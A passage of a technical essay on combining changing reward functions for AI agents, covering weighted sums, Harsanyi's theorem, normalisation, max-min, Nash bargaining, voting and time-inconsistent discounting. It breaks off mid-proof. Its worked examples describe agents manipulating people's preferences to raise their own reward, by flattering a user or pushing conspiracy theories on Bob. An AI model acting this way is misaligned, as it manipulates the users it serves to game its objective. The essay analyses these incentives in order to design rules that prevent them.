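Carroll and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that for any objective U(ξ) in a DR-MDP, there is an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies. In the MDP they construct, each state records everything that has happened so far, including the person's cognitive states. The reward is 0 at every step except the last, when the agent receives U(ξ) for the complete trajectory, so a policy that is optimal for this reward is also optimal for U.

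The theorem applies equally to every objective, including one that rewards the agent for each burger it sends to the wrong address. In the flattery example, a designer could make the final reward equal to the real-time score, and the agent would flatter. If the final reward were the strict function's total instead, the agent would do nothing. The two MDPs have the same states, actions and transition probabilities, and each has a single reward function, so having a single reward function is no reason to choose one over the other.

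The structure of the original problem may not identify the right objective either. Carroll and colleagues compare Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudges when she is tired, but once energised she wants them, including for the times when she is tired. Her example has the same numbers and transitions as Bob's. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but might approve of nudging Diana, and no objective that depends only on the mathematics can do both. Carroll and colleagues admit that a fuller model might distinguish the two cases, but they doubt that designers could include everything relevant in practice.

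### How much weight should each self have?

One can defend the real-time objective by denying that the desires of past selves count in the present. Elsewhere in *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit recalls that as a young man he wanted above all to be a poet. He later lost this desire, though he never came to think poetry less worthwhile. He doesn't seem to still have a strong reason to write poems. But Parfit asks why, if a desire can lose its force because it is past, future desires should count as much as present ones.

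Ignoring past reward functions does not justify the real-time choice in the earlier example, where x and y each score 1 by one function and −3 by the other. Suppose the agent ignores past functions and weights present and future ones equally. At the first step, x and y each score 1 − 3 = −2, which is worse than doing nothing, so the agent does nothing. At the second step only the late function still counts, so it chooses y. This plan totals −3 by the early function and 1 by the late one, and no alternative is better by both. The late function's −3 for x is enough to rule out x at the first step, although counting it requires adding scores from the two functions.

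*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) develops a general method for combining selves. In one case, Aneri is choosing between jobs in conservation and the police. The conservation job suits her present values, which include some room for self-direction. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and that job will then suit her new values very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. The real-time objective would tend to favour the police because of that small difference, even though her present self would find the work frustrating.

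Pettigrew's solution treats a person as a group of selves. It takes a weighted sum of how the different selves value each outcome and combines it with the person's present beliefs about how likely each outcome is. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short essay on the same theme, he argues that people owe some weight to future selves whom their decisions will affect, and may owe some to past selves who made sacrifices for them. He accepts that these duties leave the exact weights largely open. The method also needs a common scale, and the book has a chapter on finding one.

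The philosopher Susanne Burri objects that this freedom gives people little guidance. Burri's *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022) considers Fernando, who could sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now but knows that in retirement he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to give more weight to selves psychologically closer to the present one, which favours charity. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. The same reasoning favours the portraits, but Burri thinks one could reasonably give more weight to the later self because its values are morally better.

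Flattery raises a different problem for weights. Both selves already agree, and any fixed weights would preserve that agreement. But suppose each function's weight is the share of the ten steps for which it is in force, so that the agent's actions determine the weights. Inaction then scores 50, entirely from the strict function, while the influencing policy scores 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 205 = 185, the same as its real-time score.

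## Which ways of combining reward functions respect their agreement?

In the flattery example, the agent raises its score by changing which reward function is in force. Designers can prevent this by giving each reward function a weight w_θ before the agent acts, then scoring every policy by the weighted sum of its totals:

W(π) = Σ_θ w_θ · EU_θ(π).

If no weight is negative and at least one is positive, the policy with the highest score is never one that every reward function rejects. Suppose that π′ has a higher total than π by every reward function. The difference between their scores is

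W(π′) − W(π) = Σ_θ w_θ · [EU_θ(π′) − EU_θ(π)].

Every bracket is positive, so the whole sum is positive and π can't have the highest score.

With a weight of 1 on each function, ten inactions score 50 + 250 = 300 and the influencing policy scores 5 + 205 = 210. Other weights don't reverse this, because inaction leads by 45 points on each function and therefore leads the weighted sum by 45 times the sum of the weights. The designers don't need to find the right weights to stop this kind of flattery.

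Fixed weights also deal with the x and y example, in which the reward function changes whatever the agent does. If the early function has weight w and the late one has weight 1 − w, action x scores w − 3(1 − w) = 4w − 3 at either step, and y scores 1 − 4w. The agent chooses x twice if w is above 3/4, y twice if w is below 1/4, and inaction if w is in between, so no value of w makes it choose x and then y.

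If a reward function has zero weight, a policy can be optimal without being Pareto-efficient. For example, if only Alice's craving function counts, ordinary and double burgers tie, so the assistant may order double burgers even though ordinary ones are better by her health-minded function. When all the functions have positive weights, every optimal policy is Pareto-efficient.

### Can a weighted sum reach every compromise?

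If the agent can choose between policies at random, the expected totals it can achieve form a convex set, meaning that the set contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at the start to decide which of two policies to follow. Under every reward function, its expected total is halfway between the totals of the two policies. Other odds give the other points on the line between them.

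*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) reaches the same result by counting how often a policy takes each action in each state. The expected return is found by multiplying each frequency by its reward and adding the results. The possible frequencies form a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides, so the possible returns form a convex set too.

If a policy is Pareto-efficient, no achievable totals are better by every reward function, so a straight line (or a plane, with three functions) can separate the achievable totals from those that would be better by every function. The slope of the line gives non-negative weights, some of which may be zero, for which this policy is the best.

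Without randomisation, a weighted sum can fail to select a policy under any weights, even when no other policy is better by both reward functions. Suppose there are only three policies, with totals of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If the weights add up to 1, the third policy always scores 4 and the better of the other two scores at least 5, so no weights select the third. A coin toss between the first two would average (5, 5), which is better than the third by both functions.

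Weighting the reward functions has a practical drawback in the example of Alice's four evenings. For any mixture of refusals, ordinary burgers and inaction, the two functions' totals add up to zero, so all these policies tie under equal weights. With a weight of 0.51 on the health-minded function and 0.49 on the craving one, the assistant refuses every evening. Swapping the weights makes it order a burger every evening. Doing what she asks is best only when the weights are exactly equal, where it ties with many other policies.

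### What goes wrong when the weights move

The real-time score in the flattery example is also a weighted sum, but its weights w_θ(π), the shares of steps for which each function is in force, depend on the policy. The difference between the scores of π′ and π is now

Σ_θ w_θ(π′) · [EU_θ(π′) − EU_θ(π)] + Σ_θ [w_θ(π′) − w_θ(π)] · EU_θ(π).

The first sum can't be negative if every function ranks π′ higher. The second comes from the shift in weights and can have either sign. If π′ is constant inaction and π is the influencing policy, the first sum is 45. Inaction raises the strict function's weight from 0.1 to 1 and lowers the generous function's from 0.9 to 0, so the second sum is 0.9 × 5 − 0.9 × 205 = −180. The total is −135, which equals 50 − 185.

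The real-time score can also differ between policies that have identical totals under each reward function. Over two steps that begin with the strict function in force, influence followed by inaction totals 5 under the strict function and 45 under the generous one, and so does inaction followed by influence. But the real-time score is 25 for the first policy and 5 for the second.

More generally, a rule respects agreement if it depends only on the totals and its score rises whenever all of them rise. Weighted sums meet both conditions, but so do other rules.

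Developers of language models often use a weighted sum with an extra term. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) sets out the usual form, which subtracts a penalty for how far the model's replies depart from those of a reference model. The penalty weakens the guarantee that training favours a policy that scores higher on every reward function. Suppose the weights add up to 1 and a new policy scores 2 points higher on every reward function but incurs 3 more points of penalty. Its total is 1 point lower, so training favours the old policy. Developers may accept this because they distrust learned rewards for unfamiliar replies.

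Fitting one reward function to everyone's comparisons, as developers do in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can also fail to respect what everyone agrees on. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the usual statistical model, Bradley-Terry-Luce, and broad generalisations of it fail basic requirements for combining preferences.

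Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, study agreement in a model trained on several principles, such as helpfulness and low toxicity. A reply can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still receive a higher reward. In their setting, each principle and the learned reward are directions in a space of features. The reward would respect agreement if its direction were a non-negative weighted sum of the principles' directions, but the fitting doesn't guarantee this. They restore agreement in an idealised case where the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a different learning algorithm that produces fewer violations than the linear Bradley-Terry-Luce model.

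### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published a stronger argument for fixed weights in 1955. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, restates it for reinforcement learning. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Each individual ranking of policies satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
- The combined ranking satisfies them too.
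- If every individual ranking is indifferent between two policies, so is the combined one. This condition is called Pareto indifference.

The axioms require a ranking to be complete, consistent and free of sudden jumps as probabilities change. They also require independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than a gamble between B and C at the same odds. Any ranking that satisfies the axioms can be represented by an expected value. Harsanyi concludes that the combined value must be a constant plus a weighted sum of the individual values. Pitis stresses that the weights are the same in every state and for every policy.

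Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give a self-contained proof and mention that Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake. Suppose that in every individual ranking, option d is worth as much as a plus b minus c. Everyone is then indifferent between a coin toss over a and b and a coin toss over c and d. By Pareto indifference, the combined ranking is too, so the same formula gives its value for d from its values for a, b and c. The proof sets aside options that depend on others in this way until none of the remaining options does. The individual values of the remaining options are varied enough that, whatever their combined values are, some weighted sum of the individual values plus a constant matches them. The same sum must then match the combined values of the options set aside.

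The real-time objective is an expected score, so it satisfies the axioms. It doesn't use fixed weights on the totals, so it must violate Pareto indifference somewhere. The two-step policies with real-time scores of 25 and 5 are an example, since each reward function ranks them equally.

Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights. Pitis keeps this option open for deviant preferences, so that if everyone is indifferent except a sociopath, the combined ranking may oppose the sociopath. Peitler and Schlag exclude negative weights by requiring the combined ranking to favour anything that is better for someone and worse for no one. If the combined ranking must also treat everyone alike, the weights are equal. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses this version to justify learning a reward function that adds up users' utilities. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a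 ranking that violates the Pareto principle only slightly is still close to a weighted sum.

One objection is that the theorem requires everyone to use the same probabilities, as Pitis notes. Two people may both want to bet on a match because each expects to win, but their agreement is then a poor reason to arrange the bet. Carroll and colleagues' model avoids the problem by giving all the reward functions the same transition probabilities, though a real Alice's expectations of a diet might change from day to day.

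Others object that sums ignore distribution. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that a sum treats a population where half the people have a welfare of 1 and half have 0 as equally good as one where everyone has 0.5. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises preference aggregation on practical, political and foundational grounds. It argues that even someone who accepts Harsanyi's sum as an ideal may often do better with other rules in practice.

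In sequential decisions, the weighted sum may not reduce to an ordinary reward for each step if the reward functions discount the future at different rates.

### Choosing a scale

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, and choosing them depends on the scale of each reward function. Alamdari and colleagues note that doubling one person's rewards can change the best policy for the sum. With fixed weights, constants like the generous function's extra 20 points no longer matter, so the designers only need to compare the gaps between policies across reward functions. If they get the scale wrong, the agent may settle conflicts badly, but it will still respect agreement.

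Range normalisation rescales each reward function so that its worst policy scores 0 and its best policy scores 1. In the flattery example, the strict totals run from 0 for ten influences to 50 for ten inactions, and the generous totals run from 200 to 250. After normalisation the two functions are identical, and both give 1 to constant inaction and 0.1 to the influencing policy.

In Alice's case, range normalisation makes the result depend on options that nobody would choose. Without the double burgers, the totals by each of her functions run from −4 to 4, and refusing every evening ties with ordering ordinary burgers. The double burgers total −8 by the health-minded function. Including them widens that function's range from 8 to 12, which reduces its weight, while the craving function's range stays at 8. Refusing then scores 1 + 0 = 1 and ordinary burgers score 1/3 + 1 = 4/3, so the assistant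 orders ordinary burgers.

Peitler and Schlag argue that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. They require the combined ranking to satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, respect agreement and treat individuals alike. As in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, no rule can meet these requirements if it must ignore both which options are available and what people think of unavailable ones. They relax one of these two restrictions at a time, just enough to make a rule possible. The only rule left normalises over the available options if those may affect the ranking, or over every possible option in the setting if opinions about unavailable options may affect it.

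Peitler and Schlag also apply their first rule to a person's selves over time. Suppose someone divides a sum of 1 between two periods and gets a value of √c from spending c. The first self cares equally about both periods, while the second doesn't care about what has already been spent. The most the first self can get is √½ + √½ ≈ 1.41, and the most the second can get is 1. The rule divides each self's total value by its maximum and adds the results, so the value of spending gets a weight of 0.71 in the first period and 1.71 in the second. The best plan leaves about 85% of the money for the second period, because both selves value spending then and only one values spending in the first. Peitler and Schlag attribute this tilt towards later spending to the assumption that people don't care about past consumption, and they leave open whether that assumption is plausible.

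In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord mainly study how to normalise moral theories for someone who is unsure which one is true. This problem has the same form as combining rival guesses at a reward function. They prefer to normalise over all the decisions a person might face, because normalising separately within each decision can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A. Normalising separately also prevents a theory from treating some decisions as more important than others.

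One argument against range normalisation uses the case of Sophie, who gives 1% credence to an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% to a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. The absolutist theory puts lying in the worst category of action, so range normalisation treats it as being as bad as the ten billion lives of agony. Sophie would then have to tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

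Their alternative equalises the variance of the scores, which measures how widely they spread around their average. A theory that puts almost every option at one of two extremes has a high variance for its range, so variance normalisation shrinks its scores. In Alice's case, this reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, and the assistant still orders burgers. If the assistant's five possible actions on an evening count equally, the craving function gets 1.14 times the scale factor of the health-minded one, compared with 1.5 times under range normalisation.

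The variance also depends on the weight given to each option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the decision-maker's prior probabilities over options as weights, but for an AI system, a designer would have to choose these probabilities. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online post about the same project, states that any normalisation that respects agreement and has no dictator depends on irrelevant options and is vulnerable to lying.

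### Protecting the worst-off reward function

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several ways to combine preferences explicitly instead of pooling everyone's labels. One is max-min, which selects the policy whose lowest total is as high as possible. Max-min respects agreement. If every reward function gives π′ a higher total than π, then the function that gives π′ its lowest total gives π an even lower one, so the lowest total of π is below that of π′.

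Max-min can also be written as a weighted sum whose weights change with the policy. *MPO* (2025), a method for mixing language models trained on different preferences, uses this connection. Each policy gets the weights that make its sum as low as possible, so all the weight goes to the reward function with the lowest total. The agent can't gain by moving weight to a function that gives higher numbers, as it can with real-time reward.

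With Alice's original numbers, max-min selects the compromise. Doing what she asks has a lowest total of 0, as does doing nothing, while refusing every evening and ordering burgers every evening each have a lowest total of −4. But max-min compares levels between the two functions, so adding a constant to one of them can again change the result. Subtracting 2 from every health-minded score doesn't change how that function ranks any policies, but it reduces the lowest total for doing what she asks to −8. The lowest total for refusing every evening is still −4, so the assistant refuses.

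*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies max-min to groups of users with different preferences. The method works without knowing in advance who belongs to which group. It assigns each user to the reward model that best explains their choices, refits the models and repeats until the groups stop changing. Then, in each round of training, it updates the language model to raise the expected reward of the group for which it is lowest.

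When one group supplied ten times as much data as the other, a single reward model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's. On one of three datasets, a language model trained with a single reward under the same imbalance beat the base model 56% of the time by the majority's standard and 45% by the minority's. With max-min training, the win rates were 57.8% and 55.6%. A single reward trained on equal amounts of data from both groups came closer to this, at 55.9% and 52.6%, so much of the gap reflects the imbalance in the data. The test used only 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, and a win rate based on 50 comparisons has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

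Designers with an ensemble of reward models, each an imperfect guess at the same aim, can use max-min as a precaution, but the result can depend on whether they take the minimum at each step or over the totals. Suppose one model scores a first action 3 and a second action −1, while another scores them −1 and 3. Both models give a total of 2 for doing both actions and 0 for doing nothing. If the designers take the lower score at each step and then add, the two actions score −2 and the agent does nothing, even though both models rank doing nothing below doing both actions. Taking the lower of the two totals avoids this.

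Max-min gives a lot of influence to whichever reward function is hardest to satisfy. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* notes that when welfare can't be negative, one person at zero makes the lowest welfare zero, however well everyone else does. For a person whose reward function can change, the hardest function to satisfy may belong to a version of them that would exist only under some strange policy.

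### Bargaining from a baseline

Nash bargaining avoids the need for a common scale by measuring gains from a baseline. If d_θ is the baseline total by reward function θ, the rule maximises the product of the gains:

Π_θ [EU_θ(π) − d_θ].

Adding a constant to a reward function changes the policy's total and the baseline total equally, so the gain over the baseline stays the same. Multiplying the function by a positive number multiplies every policy's product of gains by that number. Neither change affects which policy the rule chooses. The product also rises when all the gains rise, provided that the rule considers only policies at least as good as the baseline according to every reward function.

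That restriction is essential. In the flattery example with inaction as the baseline, the influencing policy is 45 points worse than inaction under each reward function. Without the restriction, its combined score would be (−45) × (−45) = 2,025, higher than inaction's score of 0.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares Nash bargaining with other rules when two agents divide a pie. If the first agent gets a share x, its value is x and the second agent's value is √(1 − x). With no deal, both get nothing. Nash bargaining gives the first agent 67% of the pie, for values of 0.67 and 0.58. Max-min gives it 62%, which equalises the values at 0.62. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which equalises gains as fractions of the most each agent could get, gives the same split. Maximising the sum of the values gives the first agent 75%, for values of 0.75 and 0.5.

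All these divisions are Pareto-efficient, so each is the best for some fixed weights. The Nash division maximises the weighted sum in which each agent's weight is 1 divided by its gain, about 1.5 for the first and 1.73 for the second. In effect, the weights in Nash bargaining depend on everything the agents could achieve.

The designers still need to choose the baseline, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* says they usually leave implicit. Carroll and colleagues suggest dividing the gains relative to inaction fairly between a person's selves, but this doesn't settle Alice's case. No policy improves on inaction by both of her functions, so the highest product of the two gains is 0, and the rule can't choose between the policies that reach it. If the baseline were sending burgers to the wrong address, doing what she asks would gain 4 points by each function, for a score of 16.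 Refusing every evening would gain 8 by one and nothing by the other, for a score of 0.

Nash bargaining also conflicts with the axioms behind Harsanyi's theorem. Peitler and Schlag consider two outcomes worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) to two people, with a baseline of (0, 0). A fair coin toss between them is worth (0.5, 0.5), which Nash bargaining ranks above either outcome. The independence axiom implies that a mixture can't be better than both of its outcomes. Someone who cares about fair chances may think the axiom is wrong here, but an agent that reapplied Nash bargaining after the coin landed would want to toss it again.

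*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) compares selecting training methods and settings by the sum of the agents' returns with selecting them by Nash welfare, a score based on the product of those returns. In Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if some players spend time removing pollution, selecting by the sum produced 1,405 apples and a Nash welfare of 65. Selecting by Nash welfare produced 1,353 apples, about 4% fewer, but divided them more equally, with a Nash welfare of 270. In another game, Commons Harvest, selecting by Nash welfare made the agents equal by lowering their production to the level of a standard learning algorithm.

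A product can also serve as the training reward. *GTAlign* (2025) compared four rewards for training language models: the user's welfare alone, a welfare score for the model alone, a linear combination of the two, and a Cobb-Douglas combination, which multiplies powers of the two. Training on the Cobb-Douglas reward produced the highest social welfare, with an average improvement of 7.2% across tasks.

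### Voting over policies

Voting rules use each reward function only to rank policies. Under the Borda count, for example, each function gives a policy one point for every other policy it ranks lower. Applying these rules is difficult because even a small decision process has an enormous number of policies.

Alamdari and colleagues measure a volume of policies instead of counting them. Each point in their polytope represents a policy, which may choose its actions at random. A policy's rank under a reward function is the fraction of the polytope's volume occupied by policies that score lower under that function, and its Borda score is the sum of these fractions across the reward functions. Adding a constant to a reward function or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the ranks or the Borda scores. If a policy's rank rises under every reward function, its Borda score rises too.

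Counting random policies also preserves information about the strength of preferences. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example with two outcomes. In outcome x, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth child dies. In outcome y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. A majority vote favours x. Adding other conceivable outcomes doesn't help an ordinary Borda count. Suppose there are four more, in each of which a different one of the first four children dies and the other four children get 1,001 toys each. With ties split evenly, y comes last with 5 points, and every other outcome has 14.

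The volume version ranks y above x. For each of the first four children, almost any lottery over the six outcomes carries more than a tiny risk of death, so it is worse than getting 1,000 toys for certain. Moving from x to y lowers the rank only slightly for each of them, but raises it from the bottom almost to the top for the fifth child. Using this rule still requires assuming that beating a given fraction of policies means the same thing for everyone.

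Alamdari and colleagues also propose max-quantile fairness, which chooses the policy whose lowest rank across the reward functions is as high as possible. They prove that there is always a policy that scores higher than at least 1/e (about 37%) of the polytope under every reward function. Another of their rules gives groups veto power in proportion to their size. For example, 60% of the people can block a policy if they all prefer the same set of alternatives to it and that set makes up more than 40% of the polytope's volume.

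Some voting rules are hard to compute. Under plurality, a policy gets a vote only from the reward functions for which it is optimal, and finding even an approximate winner can be intractable. The paper leaves open how hard the Borda rule is to compute, though practical programs can approximate it.

In the paper's experiment, an agent can inspect one of five warehouses at a time, and incidents may occur in the others. Different people care about different warehouses and express their penalties on randomly chosen scales. The results below are for five people who each care about one warehouse. Lower is better for the Gini index, which measures inequality, and higher is better for Nash welfare.

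| Rule | Gini index | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of returns | 0.439 | 0.050 |
| Max-min | 0.286 | 0.221 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 |

The sum did so badly because it almost ignored one person. This is good evidence that raw sums and raw max-min are sensitive to scale, but it doesn't show that voting would beat a sum of normalised returns, which the comparison didn't include.

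### What the rules do with Bob

Agreement between the reward functions doesn't help the agent decide how to treat Bob, whose natural reward function favours leaving him alone and whose acquired one favours conspiracy theories. Suppose the agent shows him conspiracy theories at k of ten steps. The total is 100 − 110k by the natural function and −1,000 + 200k by the acquired one. Raising k lowers the first total and raises the second, so the two functions never agree that one value of k is better than another. The rules for combining them lead to very different choices.

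| Rule | Steps on which Bob sees conspiracy theories |
|---|---|
| Sum of the raw totals | 10 |
| Sum after range normalisation | Any number, all tied |
| Borda count over the eleven values of k | Any number, all tied |
| Max-min on the raw totals | 4 |
| Nash bargaining from inaction | 0 |

Range normalisation and the Borda count give the reward function Bob would have as a conspiracy theorist as much weight as his current one, even though he will become a conspiracy theorist only if the agent makes him one. Under Nash bargaining, the agent leaves Bob alone because measuring gains from inaction gives his natural reward function a veto. The same baseline would stop the agent from nudging Diana to exercise.

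### Replacing the sum over time

Another approach is to keep the rewards in force at each step but replace their sum with a different summary of the run. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses summaries such as the maximum, minimum or mean. The maximum may suit drug discovery, where only the best compound matters, and the minimum may suit self-driving, where the worst moment matters most.

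The method works because an agent can compute many of these summaries one reward at a time. For example, the maximum reward in a run is the larger of the first reward and the maximum of the rest. The maximum therefore satisfies an equation like the one standard algorithms use for sums, so those algorithms need only modest changes. Changing the summary can change which policy is best, even when the rewards stay the same.

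In the flattery example, the maximum still favours influence over inaction, by 25 to 5, as does the mean, by 18.5 to 5. The minimum favours inaction, by 5 to 0, because the first act of influence scores 0 while the strict function is in force. But if the person starts out flattered, the influencing policy never scores below 20, while inaction brings back the strict function and falls to 5. The minimum then favours influence, although both reward functions still rank it below inaction. The minimum also fails in the x and y example, where x followed by y scores 1 at each step and inaction scores 0.

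The summary can respect agreement if the designers apply it to each reward function separately. Under the strict function, the minimum over the ten steps is then 5 for inaction and 0 for the influencing policy. Under the generous function, it is 25 for inaction and 20 for the influencing policy. A sum of these minima with fixed weights favours inaction, whichever function is in force at the start. The earlier proof still holds if minima replace the totals and "better" means a higher minimum. Designers who share Parfit's doubts about adding up the moments of a life can therefore drop the sum over time and keep the fixed weights.

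## What if the reward functions discount the future at different rates?

Fixed weights preserve agreement among the reward functions when an agent compares the total rewards of its policies and then carries out the best one. But many agents plan again at every step, counting only the rewards still to come. Replanning does no harm if all the reward functions share a discount factor, but if their discount factors differ, the agent may abandon its plan every day, even though its weights and information stay the same.

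People who share an AI system may well differ in patience. Pitis gives the example of a household robot that serves a married couple. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) cites an estimate that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to live about 50% longer than he will, which gives her more reason to save.

### The Procrastinator's Peril

In an example that Pitis calls the Procrastinator's Peril, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play earns 0.5 under the play objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work earns 0.3 under the work objective, which has a discount factor of 0.9. Neither action earns anything under the other objective. The agent adds the two discounted totals with equal weight.

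| Plan | Play total | Work total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it again decides to play for one day and then work. It ends up playing forever, which has the lowest sum in the table.

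Today, the agent values playing tomorrow at 0.25 and working tomorrow at 0.27, so it plans to work. When tomorrow comes, it values playing at 0.5 and working at 0.3, so it prefers to play.

This failure differs from Carroll and colleagues' flattery example, in which both reward functions rank the policy below inaction. Playing forever is the best possible outcome by the play objective, so no alternative is better by both objectives. But playing forever is bad by the combined objective, which the agent used when it chose to play each day.

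On any given day, the agent values working forever from then on at 3.00 and playing forever at 1.00. If we treat each day's planner as having its own reward function, which counts only the days to come, every planner would prefer an agent that always works.

### Why the plan changes

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz analyses the problem for a single person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time, discounts each date by its distance from the present, and later reconsiders. Strotz shows that this person will always confirm the original plan only if they discount at a constant rate. With a constant rate, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

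The play and work objectives each discount at a constant rate, but their sum does not. Jackson and Yariv show why with two people, Constantine and Patience, whose daily discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8. Both enjoy any given reward equally, and they choose the option with the higher sum of their discounted values. Offered 10 units today or 15 tomorrow, they take the 10, because 10 + 10 = 20 and 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5. If both rewards come a day later, the sums are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15.

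Their combined weight on a reward t days away is 0.5ᵗ + 0.8ᵗ. The first day of delay multiplies this weight by 0.65. For distant rewards, another day multiplies it by almost 0.8, because Constantine's share of the weight is close to zero. The pair therefore seem less patient about a delay that starts today than about one that starts next month. With a large population whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on day t is exactly 1/(1 + t). This is hyperbolic discounting, a standard description of human impulsiveness, even though each person in the population discounts at a constant rate.

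Replanning can also lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than another they could have had. Adding an option to Jackson and Yariv's example shows this. Suppose that today the couple can sign up for 10.2 units tomorrow. If they decline, they can choose tomorrow between 10 units at once and 15 the day after. Signing up is worth 10.2 × 1.3 = 13.26 and waiting for the 15 is worth 13.35, so they decline. Tomorrow they change their minds and take the 10. Both would have preferred 10.2 units that day, whatever their discount factors.

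Strotz describes two ways to deal with such reversals. One is precommitment, in which people bind their later selves. Strotz, for example, chose to have a nine-month academic salary paid over twelve months, despite the lost interest. The other is consistent planning, in which people choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. If Constantine and Patience foresee that they will take the 10, they will compare 13.26 with 13 and sign up.

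Foresight alone doesn't stop the agent from procrastinating. Playing today doesn't change tomorrow's options, so if the agent expects to make the same later choices either way, it gains 0.2 by playing. It would choose to work only if it expected a day of play to affect its later behaviour. For example, if it expected one lapse to lead to endless play, it would compare 3.00 for working with 1.00 for playing. That expectation could sustain itself, but only if the agent could remember whether it had ever lapsed.

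Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove that a rational policy exists for an agent that knows its discounting is time-inconsistent. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) takes an equilibrium approach to a firm whose shareholders discount at different rates. In that setting, even a plain average of the shareholders' valuations makes the planner time-inconsistent.

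### Could the agent average the discount factors?

Applying the average discount factor to everyone would prevent reversals, but Jackson and Yariv show that it can make the agent choose an option everyone rejects. The table applies their example to rewards of about 10 units a day for three days. A person with a discount factor of 0 cares only about the first day, and one with a discount factor of 1 counts all three days equally.

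| Rewards on days 1, 2 and 3 | Value at discount factor 0 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

The impatient person and the patient one both prefer rewards of 11, 4 and 16 over three days to rewards of 10 each day. An agent that uses their average discount factor, 0.5, prefers 10 each day. The impatient person likes the larger reward on the first day, and the patient person likes the larger reward on the third. An agent with an intermediate discount factor doesn't value these gains enough to make up for the loss on the second day.

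Jackson and Yariv prove that this happens with any compromise. If a collective objective is consistent over time, respects unanimous preferences and varies smoothly with the rewards, it must use the discount factor of one member. When all the members have different discount factors, that member is a dictator whose preferences alone count. The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), keeps this result, and *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) describes the same dilemma for groups that give their members constant weights.

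Majority voting does no better, because the majority preferences form a cycle. If the three columns of the table are three voters, a majority prefers 11, 4, 16 to 10, 10, 10. A different majority prefers 12, 4, 13 to 11, 4, 16, and a third prefers 10, 10, 10 to 12, 4, 13.

*Monotone additive statistics* (2021) shows how to avoid this problem in a narrower setting, time lotteries, where chance decides when a reward arrives. A group can follow its members' preferences when they all agree, have no dictator, and still rank these lotteries the same way however far off they are. This works only if the group's ranking can depart from expected discounted utility, the form that reinforcement learning normally uses.

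### Pitis's impossibility theorem

Pitis proves a similar result for Markov decision processes, where the agent may be uncertain about what its actions will lead to. The theorem keeps the assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem, expected utility (the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms) and Pareto indifference, and adds two main conditions:

- Dynamic consistency: if the agent prefers today to follow policy A from tomorrow instead of policy B, it still prefers A when tomorrow comes. The individual rankings must have this property too.
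- Unrestricted domain: the method of combining must work for any individual rankings, including ones with different discount factors.

Pitis also requires every individual ranking to have some effect on the combined one, which excludes dictatorship. If there are at least three policies, none of them a mixture of the other two, no method meets all the conditions.

The proof calculates one quantity in two ways. Suppose there are two objectives, and the agent takes a certain action today and then follows either policy A or policy B. Today's reward is the same in both cases, so the policies can differ only in future rewards. Let D₁ and D₂ be the amounts by which A is better than B tomorrow, according to each objective. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is a sum with fixed weights w₁ and w₂.

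If we discount each objective at its own rate and then add, A's advantage today is

w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂.

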